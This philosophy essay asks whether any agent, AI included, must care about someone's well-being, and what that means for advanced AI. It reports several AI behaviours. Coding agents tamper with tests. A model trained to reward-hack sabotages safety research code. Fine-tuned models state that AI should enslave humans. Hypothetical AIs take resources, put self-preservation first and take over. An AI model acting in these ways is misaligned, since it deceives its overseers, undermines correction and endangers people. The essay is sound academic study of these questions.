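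We can imagine Ruth's concern for herself shrinking to nothing, as Victor's concern for others did. Suppose she is a nurse. She still eats, sleeps and sees a doctor when she is ill, because her patients need her to be fit, much as Otto needed to stay alive until the auction. Her patients want food and relief from pain, so she has plenty to do, whereas people who wanted only to help one another would have nothing to help with. We can explain what she does without supposing that she wants anything for herself.

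It is less clear that a human could be like this. If being in pain involves wanting the pain to stop, then Ruth has a self-regarding desire whenever she burns her hand, however little that desire affects what she decides. But this would not apply to an agent like Artemis, who feels no pain.

### Putting the two human cases together

Victor and Ruth are relevant to different requirements, and neither is relevant to all three. The table also includes the machine at the observatory, which wanted to study the stars and didn't care about anyone.

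| Agent | Wants its own good | Wants someone else's good | Requirement it would refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor, if he cares about nobody else | Yes | No | Concern for others |
| Ruth, if she no longer cares about herself | No | Yes | Self-regard |
| The machine at the observatory | No | No | All three |

An agent that can do without concern for others, or without concern for itself, may not be able to do without both. Similarly, a person can live without her left kidney or without her right one, but she can't live without both unless something else does their work. In the earlier model with five core desires, an agent could lack concern for itself or for its companion, but not both.

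So the well-being requirement could still be true even if Victor and Ruth are as we have described them, because Victor wants his own life to go well and Ruth wants her patients' lives to go well.

The two cases don't give the requirement much support either. Researchers studied kidney donors and people high in psychopathy because of how they treat others, and had no reason to look for people who wanted nobody's life to go well. Severe clinical apathy comes closer to testing the requirement, but patients with it pursue very little of anything.

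## Whether today's AI systems have desires, and which

Researchers can test today's AI systems in ways that nobody could test Victor or Ruth. They can offer a system the same choice a thousand times, wiping its memory after each trial, and inspect every number inside it. It is less clear whether any of this could show that the system wants something.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which take in text and estimate the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, mostly written by people, and then usually train it to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. To reply, the chatbot picks a likely next piece of text, adds it to the conversation and repeats.

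Suppose Dana manages a clinic whose booking program sometimes gives two patients the same appointment. She asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix it. The agent finds the file that assigns appointments, changes it, runs a test, and tries something else when the test fails. We would naturally say that the agent wanted to stop the double bookings and thought the fault was in that file. If that is literally true, we can also ask whether the agent cared about the patients.

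### Model, character or running agent

Dana might say that "the AI" wants to fix her program, but that desire could belong to any of several things. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, virtual instances of the model, and virtual threads, each of which follows a single conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate because a conversation can pass between several computers, and each computer can handle parts of many conversations.

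Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-desires, meaning roughly that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had desires, whether or not it really has them. A pure interpretationist, who thinks being interpretable this way is enough for having desires, would call it an agent with real desires.

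The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the character we seem to be talking to does not correspond to any persisting thing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* includes a passage in which he compares it to Frodo Baggins. But Birch is asking whether an AI companion could have a continuous stream of consciousness. That is a more demanding question than whether it has desires, because an agent that existed for only an hour could still want something during that hour.

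For our purposes, there are three main candidates:

| What we interpret | What it is | What its desires would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained network behind every conversation | Whatever it would write after any text at all, including a villain's speeches |
| The trained character | The helpful assistant that developers train the model to produce | What the assistant does across many conversations |
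| The running agent | One conversation or task, with its own memory | What it does in that conversation or task |

Whether an AI system has desires, and which, may depend on whether we mean the model or a single agent running on it. The same model may be fixing a clinic's program for one user while it writes threats for a murderer in another user's novel. No ordinary set of desires would explain both, but the agent working on the clinic's program may still be easy to interpret.

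### The case that they have beliefs and desires

According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts very little, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire.

Attributing desires is much more useful with Dana's agent. If we assume it wants to stop the double bookings, we can predict that it will search for the file if Dana moves it and repair anything its first attempt breaks. A complete description of the billions of numbers in the model would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict what the agent will do next.

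The explanation doesn't have to cover everything. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, our beliefs and desires don't explain why we shiver or stumble over words. Similarly, a model may invent a university for a professor and still be interpretable if it then puts her office in the right city. If it contradicted itself about everything, an interpretationist would deny that it had any beliefs.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the best candidates for having desires are language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories and a procedure for making plans. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant had a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program recorded each inhabitant's observations, and the language model used this record to plan the inhabitant's next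 day.

One inhabitant's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The inhabitant met all the others, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions. It is hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning that goal. Someone else wrote the goal into the description, but we also get many of our desires from other people.

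Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think coding agents provide striking new evidence for desires, because such agents divide a task into steps, follow a plan and revise it when it fails. But they mention three complications:

- Users set the agents' goals.
- Most agents start each session without any memory of the last.
- The agents' behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies that different stages of training and different instructions produce, with no clear order of priority among them.

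The first two seem less serious than the third. An employee can want to finish a job that her manager chose, and a man who forgets each day by the next morning can still want breakfast. But if an agent's tendencies don't fit together, ascribing desires to it won't help us predict what it does.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action requires intentions, and they conclude that chatbots have all of these, and desires too. A critic will dispute whether chatbots answer questions at all. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks whether these systems are really answering us or producing text mechanically, and notes that we normally talk for reasons that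 involve what we want and believe. If answering requires such reasons, we can't be sure that a chatbot has answered a question until we know whether it has beliefs and desires.

### What Dana's agent might want

Even if the agent wants to stop the double bookings, it may want this only as a means. We can compare three possible final desires by changing the task, assuming in each case that the agent has only that desire:

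| Final desire | The agent could rewrite the test so that it always passes | Dana asks for a change that would hide patients' allergy warnings |
|---|---|---|
| That the test pass | Takes whichever route is easier | Makes the change if the test will still pass |
| To do what Dana asks | Fixes the program | Makes the change |
| That the patients be well | Fixes the program | Objects |

Real coding agents have sometimes tampered with tests instead of fixing the program. Many would also warn Dana about the allergies, as we would expect if they cared about the patients.

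An agent's concern for patients could be real even if it learned to object because its developers rewarded such objections, just as Iris's concern for Tom would have been real even if she had become fond of him for selfish reasons. To find out, we would need to know whether the agent protects patients in situations unlike those in its training, and when nobody could approve or disapprove.

### Unstable answers and role-play

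Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection may be that language models are unstable. Slightly rewording a question can lead to a very different answer, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies.

One view is that each session produces a separate agent. If you ask a model for a poem today and a game of chess tomorrow, the agent that plays chess may want to beat you and have no interest in poetry. This view works well for the agent running in a given session, but we shouldn't invent a new agent every time our predictions fail. If Dana's agent fixed the bookings, restored the fault and then deleted the file, calling it three agents wouldn't explain its behavior.

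The other reply is that the model has one stable desire, such as to please the user, and says different things to different people because it is willing to lie to them. We can test this by giving it a user who would be happier with a bad answer. If the model flatters the user even when this harms them, that supports the reply, but it also means the model is less kind than it looks, because wanting someone to be pleased with you is different from wanting their life to go well.

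Some critics think chatbots are only playing a role. An actor playing Iago seems to want to ruin Othello, but he really wants to give a good performance, and he stops plotting when the play ends. Similarly, a model that can play a considerate assistant can play a murderer if we ask it to.

We can find out what an actor wants when he isn't acting, but it isn't clear that a model has any desires apart from those of its characters. Playing a role can also have real effects. If an agent plays a thief by emptying Dana's actual bank account, covering its tracks and moving the money when she finds it, we can't predict what it will do without ascribing a thief's goals to it. An interpretationist would have good reason to say that the running agent wants the money, even if the model could just as easily have played an honest character.

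Goldstein and Levinstein think these questions may be easier for philosophers who regard desires as inner states, because we have complete access to what happens inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that the methods for finding beliefs and desires inside models are too fragile, and that researchers should base these methods on what models do. Researchers who label an internal pattern "kindness" still need a reason to think it is kindness, and the obvious place to look is the behaviour it leads to.

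### Whether their words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have the intentions that people have when they speak. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models can't have intentions of that kind.
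3. So what language models write has no meaning.

For the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita who says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intended, even if everyone misunderstands her. She intended the animal if her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the equipment, led her to speak, even if she never put the intention into words.

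They give several reasons for the second premise. Models divide text into pieces that often don't match words, and give "bat" the same code whichever kind of bat is meant. Developers train models only to predict these pieces, so any beliefs a model has are about which pieces tend to occur together. Models also choose each piece partly by chance, so a model may give contradictory answers to the same question. On this view, we understand its replies much as we might read a sentence in the trail an ant has left in the sand.

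The point about codes is weaker than it looks. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a model starts with one code for each piece of text, then repeatedly revises that code using the preceding text. By the end, "bat" can have very different codes in a sentence about cricket and a sentence about caves.

Training a model to predict text may also lead it to represent something other than text. Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They trained a second program to work out, from the model's internal activity alone, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. This program was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the model's internal activity, like any code, is open to many interpretations. But the same problem, known as the problem of radical interpretation,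 arises for human brains.

Lederman and Mahowald accept a similar link between meaning and intention but argue from meaning to intention. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, give that person a new name and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the reaction that followed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. A speaker who introduces a name normally intends it to refer to someone, so Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that we supply the reference.

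Even if they are right, a system might have desires without meaning anything by its words. A cat can want its paw to stop hurting without using words, and Dana's agent changes her files as well as writing sentences about them. Their argument would be a bigger problem for studies in which researchers ask models what they prefer, because the models' answers would not report anything.

### Preferences over people's lives

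Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' stated preferences fit together. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, showed models two at a time and asked which was preferable. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for the values that best fitted the answers, using this formula:

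*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value the model gives an outcome, and σ² measures how much the value varies around that average. Φ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula was a better fit for the answers of more capable models. These models were also less likely to prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. In the largest models, the chance of such a cycle was below 1 per cent.

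Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers varied the number of people in the outcomes and worked out how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. They estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also seemed to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

These ratios are less secure than they seem. The researchers assumed that the value of saving *N* people rises with the logarithm of *N*, as *a* × ln *N* + *b*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.1 for both countries and *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same value as ten American lives, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. But if each σ² is again 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time, and it would choose ten American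 lives over one American life just as often. The ratio is so large mainly because the number of people has little effect on the model's choices.

Forcing models to choose may also create preferences they would not otherwise show. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the comparison of lives in different countries. When they let GPT-4o answer that the lives were equally valuable, most of its apparent favouritism disappeared. They also found that small changes in how researchers present questions can greatly change what models seem to value.

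GPT-4o's consistent answers are not enough to show that it had both self-regarding and other-regarding desires, even though they suggest this at face value. A novelist could answer very consistently on behalf of a character whose views she hates, and a model that predicted what a typical assistant would say might do the same. The evidence would be better if a model's choices between described outcomes also predicted what it did as an agent when it had to give something up to help someone.

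### Training that produced ill will

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or malicious, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent.

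Insecure code alone didn't have this effect. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class, the model did not become malicious. The original examples seem to have had this effect because they show an assistant secretly harming the person it is supposed to help.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside such models. They describe a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model's answers more malicious, and weakening it made them less so. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's usual behaviour. This suggests that the narrow training had changed which character the model tended to play. The model had presumably learned such a character from human writing,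 which includes many villains.

These experiments mostly concern what models say. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), also examined a model's actions. They gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

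### Whether an ill-willed model would refute the requirement

A coherent malicious model would refute the claim that an agent must have some concern for others only if its attitudes were real and it had no such concern left. None of these experiments establishes both. If only a fifth of a model's answers are malicious, the model and its trained character look more like a mixture than like someone who hates everybody.

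The running agent is a better candidate for having a desire to do harm, but to judge whether it has one, we need to know how malicious answers are distributed across conversations. Suppose researchers ask ten questions in each of many conversations, and 20 per cent of all the answers are malicious. If each answer is equally likely to be malicious, whatever came before, a conversation will contain two malicious answers on average, and only about one conversation in ten million will contain ten. But if a fifth of the conversations are malicious from beginning to end, each of those may contain an agent with a settled desire to do harm.

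Even that agent has an other-regarding desire if it wants AI to rule because it wants other AI systems to flourish. To find out, we would have to test it as we tested Iris, with chances to help people, animals and other AI systems while giving up almost nothing.

Most current chatbots seem kind because they learned from human writing, much of which expresses concern for others, and because developers then trained them to be helpful. Their apparent kindness is therefore no evidence that every agent must care about others. Similarly, if a law required every car to have a radio, finding one in every car wouldn't show that cars need radios to run.

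Their human training also makes chatbots a poor test of the core-desires claim. If they have desires, they probably have many of the ones on any plausible list, so we can't learn from them how few desires an agent needs. A chess program would be a better test. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria don't require a system to want anything worthwhile, and *AI Wellbeing* concludes that many similarly undemanding theories also imply that systems much simpler than language agents have beliefs and desires. If these theories are right, a program that wants only to win at chess may already be an agent, even though it has no desire for anyone's life to go well.

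Defenders of the well-being requirement can say that the chess program has no real desires because its behaviour is too narrow or its goal is too far from anything worth wanting. But they can't then argue that chatbots have desires merely because ascribing desires to them helps us predict what they do, since ascribing desires to the chess program also helps us predict what it does.

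## What follows for the goals of advanced AI agents

If every agent had to care about others, we might worry less about what advanced AI will do. We can set out this hope as an argument:

1. An advanced AI will be an interpretable agent.
2. Every interpretable agent wants someone's life to go well.
3. An agent that wants someone's life to go well also wants others' lives to go well.
4. An agent that wants others' lives to go well will not gravely harm people.
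5. So an advanced AI will not gravely harm people.

Line 2 is the well-being requirement. It is doubtful, but we can suppose it is true and ask whether the other premises would then establish the conclusion we want.

Imagine an AI that designs, builds and runs dams for a power company. Its main goal is to generate as much electricity as it can, and it is far more capable than any human engineer. The best site for its next dam is a valley where several thousand people live.

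### Systems that may want nothing

Bostrom allows that someone might build a system of any level of intelligence so alien that nothing in it clearly works like a belief or a desire. The dam-builder, for example, might be a program that scores billions of designs by how much electricity they would produce and sends the best one to its construction robots. If such a program wants nothing, a rule about what agents want doesn't apply to it, and it may still flood the valley.

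An interpretationist could reply that the program wants electricity, since that desire explains what it does. If it wants nothing else, line 2 would be false. A defender of line 2 could answer, as with the paperclip machine, that skilfully pursuing one goal isn't enough for having desires. Requiring more of an agent makes it easier to believe that every agent wants someone's good, but it also makes it harder to be confident that an advanced AI will be an agent.

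An AI might also have concepts that we lack. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, then points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. It may have found something they share that we have no word or concept for.

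Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that a patient interpreter could always find a translation, as a follower of Davidson might insist. We might recognise that an AI acts intelligently on its beliefs and desires but lack concepts that divide up the world as its concepts do. Or the AI might have no beliefs and desires to interpret. They expected this to be true of the AI systems they knew when they wrote the paper, although in *Going Whole Hog* they argued that chatbots have both beliefs and desires.

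If an AI had goals that we couldn't translate, line 1 would be in doubt, even though the AI wanted things. Davidson would say that an AI can't have untranslatable goals, but the company would still have a machine whose plans it couldn't understand.

Cappelen and Dever don't think such cases are hopeless, because a near match may be enough, much as a description of a painting conveys part of what it shows. They discuss the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. We can't give this rule to an AI that has no concept of harm, but we could look for a concept it does have that depends on facts about human flourishing. The well-being requirement would give us some reason to expect the AI to have a concept of this general kind, but we couldn't infer from it which concept the AI had or how closely that concept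 matched ours.

The requirement might also be a demand of rationality, which an agent can fail to meet. Bostrom considers the possibility that some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them. Even then, he says, a highly intelligent system might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. He adds that questions about whether a system is fully rational should not distract us from how much influence it could have on the world.

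### Whose well-being the AI wants

Line 3 moves from someone's well-being to the well-being of others, and we have found no good argument for that step. The dam-builder could meet the well-being requirement by caring only about itself. If it expected the company to replace it with a better machine unless it produced more electricity, concern for its own future would give it another reason to flood the valley.

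With software, it may be unclear who counts as another individual. Bostrom points out that advanced AI systems might copy themselves exactly, move between machines and swap memories. Suppose the dam-builder makes a thousand copies of itself and wants each to flourish. If the copies are separate individuals, it has a thousand other-regarding desires. It also has a reason to want more electricity, because the copies need power to run.

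Or suppose the AI cares about fish and no other creatures. It satisfies the concern-for-others requirement, but if a reservoir would be good for the fish, that concern gives it a reason to flood the valley. An AI that cared only about the engineer who designed it would also satisfy the requirement. To protect the people in the valley, we would have to show that every agent cares about human beings, including strangers.

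Davidson claims that thought depends on communication, and an AI would probably have learned to communicate from us. Like the prospector who asked where the river floods, it could still treat people as useful sources of information without caring how they fare.

### How much the AI wants it

Suppose now that the dam-builder wants the people in the valley to fare well for their own sake. It can flood the valley (plan A) or build a smaller dam upstream (plan B). Let *w* be the weight it gives to one unit of human well-being compared with one unit of electricity.

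| Plan | Electricity | Well-being people lose | Value to the AI if *w* = 1 | Value to the AI if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flood the valley | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| B: build upstream | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The AI will prefer plan B only if 60 is greater than 100 − 10*w*, so *w* must be greater than 4. If *w* is 1, the AI has a real other-regarding desire but does exactly what it would have done without one.

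More generally, if the AI must give up *c* units of its main goal to prevent *h* units of harm to people, it will do so only if *w* is greater than *c*/*h*. The same weak concern can therefore change the AI's choice in one situation but not in another. If a third design yielded 99 units of electricity and harmed no one, the AI would prefer it to plan A as long as *w* was greater than 0.1.

The best case for thinking that a weak concern would protect us is that a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to spare everyone on Earth while sacrificing very little of its other goals. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a similar thought in a dialogue between two intelligent birds who think that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. One bird expects advanced aliens to build correct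 nests as well, since it would take only a tiny fraction of their resources. The other replies that correct nests wouldn't be even a low priority for the aliens.

If every agent had to care at least slightly about human beings, an AI could not be as indifferent to our well-being as the aliens are to prime numbers. But an AI that cared slightly about well-being in general might give up less by creating new, easily contented creatures than by leaving us our land. It could also have to give up more to spare us as it became more capable. Suppose it finds a way to get a thousand times as much electricity from each site, so that plan A yields 100,000 units and plan B yields 60,000. If flooding the valley still reduces people's well-being by 10 units, *w* now has to be greater than 4,000 for the AI to choose plan B.

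Even a strong concern would not make line 4 true. With a *w* of 50, the dam-builder might still flood the valley because it believed the electricity would keep hospitals open and save more people elsewhere. It might be wrong, or it might be right and the people in the valley could still reasonably resent it. Carlsmith argues more generally, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that the usual reasons for expecting an AI to take over the world apply about as strongly to one whose long-term aims are exactly right, because power would help it achieve them. People might live well after such a takeover, but they would no longer be in charge.

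### Reasoning towards better goals

Even if being an agent doesn't require caring about people, an advanced AI might still come to care about them. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) plays devil's advocate against Bostrom and argues that reasoning might lead it to do so.

He begins by arguing that a paperclip is hard to define. We would have to decide whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paperclip if nobody is left to clip paper with it. Programmers could never answer all such questions in advance, so an AI told to make paperclips would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

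To judge that one version of its goal was better than another, an AI would need a standard, and that standard would then seem to be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the AI could use coherence as its standard, which is substantial enough to guide its reasoning but too formal to be a goal in itself. For example, it couldn't coherently aim to make paperclips from a material it believed didn't exist. It would adjust its goals and beliefs together until they fitted each other.

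Its goals would also have to fit together over time. Petersen borrows Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, like a character Parfit imagined, is indifferent to what happens to her on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Her goals conflict so much over time that she hardly seems to be one agent.

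An AI that could copy and rewrite itself would find no sharp line between its own future and that of other agents that adopted its goals, or between itself and the designers who gave it those goals. Petersen thinks it would therefore try to make its goals cohere with its designers' goals, so an AI built to make paperclips would realise that its designers wanted them for holding paper together. If the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the AI would look further back, to the people whose goals had shaped hers. It would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

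The weakest step in the argument is the one from inheriting a goal to serving the purposes behind it. A man may learn that his parents had children because they wanted someone to take over the farm, and still decide to become a dentist. The lack of a sharp line between an AI and others also doesn't remove the difference between them. An AI might give great weight to its next version, less to the one after that, and hardly any to us.

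Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He therefore relies on what an AI would believe about the boundaries between agents. But Caligula could accept that no sharp line divided him from his victims and still torture them, because he never saw suffering as worse for being his own.

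An AI with a simple enough goal would not have to work out what its goal was. We might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and Petersen admits that his argument would then give us no protection. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. That seems generous, given how many steps in his argument have to hold, but he is surely right that what it takes for an AI to have a goal deserves more attention.

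### Learning morality and reflecting on goals

As Dung explains, Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. This would make an immoral superintelligence less likely, though Railton does not claim it is impossible.

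Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one has been given, can accompany any goal. But they think an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what else matters.

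Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They see no reason why a system that can think of this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing a human hurts them and so should be avoided.

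Dung replies that a superintelligence might be able to think all of this and still have no motive to change its goal. If it wants only to win at Go, it will normally win less often after giving up that desire. It may write better ethics papers than any human and still not act on them. His reply also applies to the thought about stabbing. The program can certainly learn that stabbing hurts people, since it may need to predict what they will do next. The dispute is about whether it would accept that it should avoid hurting them and, if so, whether this would affect what it does. The example of Victor, who understood the widow's loneliness well enough to exploit it, makes it easy to imagine that the program would act no differently.

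Railton could answer that the moral sensitivity he thinks an AI must learn includes being moved, not only understanding. That would be a claim about how learning usually works, so an exception like Victor could not refute it. But the studies of psychopathy give it little support, because the cognitive differences they found were small and inconsistent.

An obvious objection to Dung is that people do reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers have died for causes they took up as adults. His better suggestion is that the process that determines goals may be separate from reasoning in many current AI systems, while humans may not be built that way.

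An agent with several final desires may have more to reflect on, because it has to decide what to do when they conflict. If the core-desires claim were true, every agent would be in this position. Such an agent might conclude that it had been giving someone's suffering too little weight, but it might just as easily drop its concern for others as a distraction. Bostrom mentions that an agent could have reason to discard part of its goals if that part took a lot of resources to store and rarely made any difference.

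Even an AI that reflected on its goals and acted on its conclusions might not protect us, because it might conclude that humanity's extinction would be ethically best. Müller and Cannon remark that this claim "has some arguments speaking in its favour", although they do not defend it.

Dung also examines another reason a superintelligence might act morally, suggested by Olle Häggström. If there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would presumably know them too. Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If they are right, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

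Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how a machine will behave. If an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The well-being requirement fails to protect us for the same reason. If the dam-builder flooded the valley without hesitation, a defender of the requirement could conclude that it had never been an agent.

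According to Dung, undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an AI can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He finds some evidence against such a dependence in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its developers define. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. Some systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely in a video game because this earned points, though nobody meant the game to be played that way.

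This evidence is indirect because a trained system does not necessarily come to want its reward. Dung also leaves open whether an AI could learn the wide range of tasks a superintelligence would have to master from an equally wide range of rewards. We can't answer this question by studying today's chatbots, given their human training.

### Strange goals and safe behaviour

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a simple argument that an AI could pursue almost any goal. Suppose a woman makes and sells tiny titanium cubes because she needs money to feed her family. She won't stop just because cubes are boring, and she has worked out how to make as many as possible. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, without needing the money. Yudkowsky and Soares add that this mind could pass an ethics exam, because it could work out which actions were good even if it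 didn't use the answers to decide what to do.

A holist could object that the woman's cube-making makes sense to us only because of her family, and that without them we no longer have an agent who wants cubes. But Yudkowsky and Soares need to claim only that a system could reliably turn titanium into cubes, whether or not we call it an agent that wants cubes.

A strange goal need not be dangerous, but Bostrom thinks it often would be, because staying in operation, keeping its present goals and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal. He calls this instrumental convergence. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that this depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal. He considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and argues that neither supports the conclusion that almost any superintelligent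 agent would have reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

If Sharadin is right, we can't infer that an AI is dangerous just from the fact that it has a goal. But the dam-builder still has an ordinary reason to take the valley, because the river is there. Whether an AI would be dangerous then depends on what it wants, what it can do and what could stop it.

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, disputes the book's conclusion on different grounds. He summarises its central argument as being that training gives AIs a tangle of strange motives, so the future they would most like is worthless to us, and that superintelligent AIs would be able to take over and bring it about. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives would be this strange, though he isn't sure, because AIs trained on human writing learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness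 early on. He then asks how much the strangeness would matter.

In his view, we need an AI that follows instructions and rejects plans that involve escaping human control, even if we would not like its favourite future. To show how this could work even if an AI's concepts are somewhat strange, he imagines two AIs. One refuses to violate honesty, and the other refuses to violate a slightly different concept, which he calls schmonesty. The two concepts agree in every training case. They will differ somewhere, but perhaps not in the cases that matter, just as two honest people may disagree about far-fetched examples and both be trustworthy in practice.

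Carlsmith suspects that small errors in a concept matter more when an AI uses it to choose what to maximise than when it uses it to rule out plans. Suppose the dam-builder thinks people are doing well whenever their hearts are beating and their stomachs are full. If it uses this idea only to reject plans that make people worse off, it will still refuse to drown anybody. If it tries to maximise well-being in this sense, it may sedate everyone and feed them through tubes. The well-being requirement is a claim about what agents want to happen, so the motive it attributes to them is the kind more sensitive to errors.

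Carlsmith explains that rules have their own problems. An AI that may not lie can look for a way to seize power without saying anything false. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when enough is at stake. In the case of the dam, the AI would have to value a rule against flooding inhabited land at more than 40 units of electricity. But if the rule has infinite weight, the AI may abandon any useful project that carries a one-in-a-million risk of breaking it. Carlsmith therefore favours rules with a large but finite weight.

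He also puts a lot of trust in limiting what AIs can do. Suppose that plan A has a probability *p* of succeeding, and that otherwise the company stops the dam-builder before it has produced any electricity or harmed anyone. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, it will choose plan B when 100*p* is less than 60, which means when *p* is below 0.6. If it cares weakly, with *w* equal to 1, it will choose plan B when 90*p* is less than 60, which means when *p* is below about 0.67. In this example, good supervision is the main reason the AI chooses plan B, and a weak concern for people changes its choice only if *p* is between 0.6 and about 0.67.

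But supervision like this may not work on an AI much more capable than its supervisors, and Carlsmith is optimistic mostly about AIs with intermediate abilities. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated AIs that are smarter than us to turn down opportunities for power.

### What a true requirement would still change

If the well-being requirement were true, no agent could want only electricity or titanium cubes. But an agent could still want electricity and give human well-being a weight of 0.001, and we could rarely tell it from an agent that wanted only electricity. The requirement would rule out only agents that give well-being no weight at all.

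The concern-for-others requirement would make a little more difference. Developers would know that any AI agent they built already cared about somebody else, so they would never have to create concern from nothing. They might be able to extend it from one individual to others, which Williams thought was a smaller step than the one from oneself to someone else. But the AI might care only about the fish, for example, so they would first have to find out whom it cared about.

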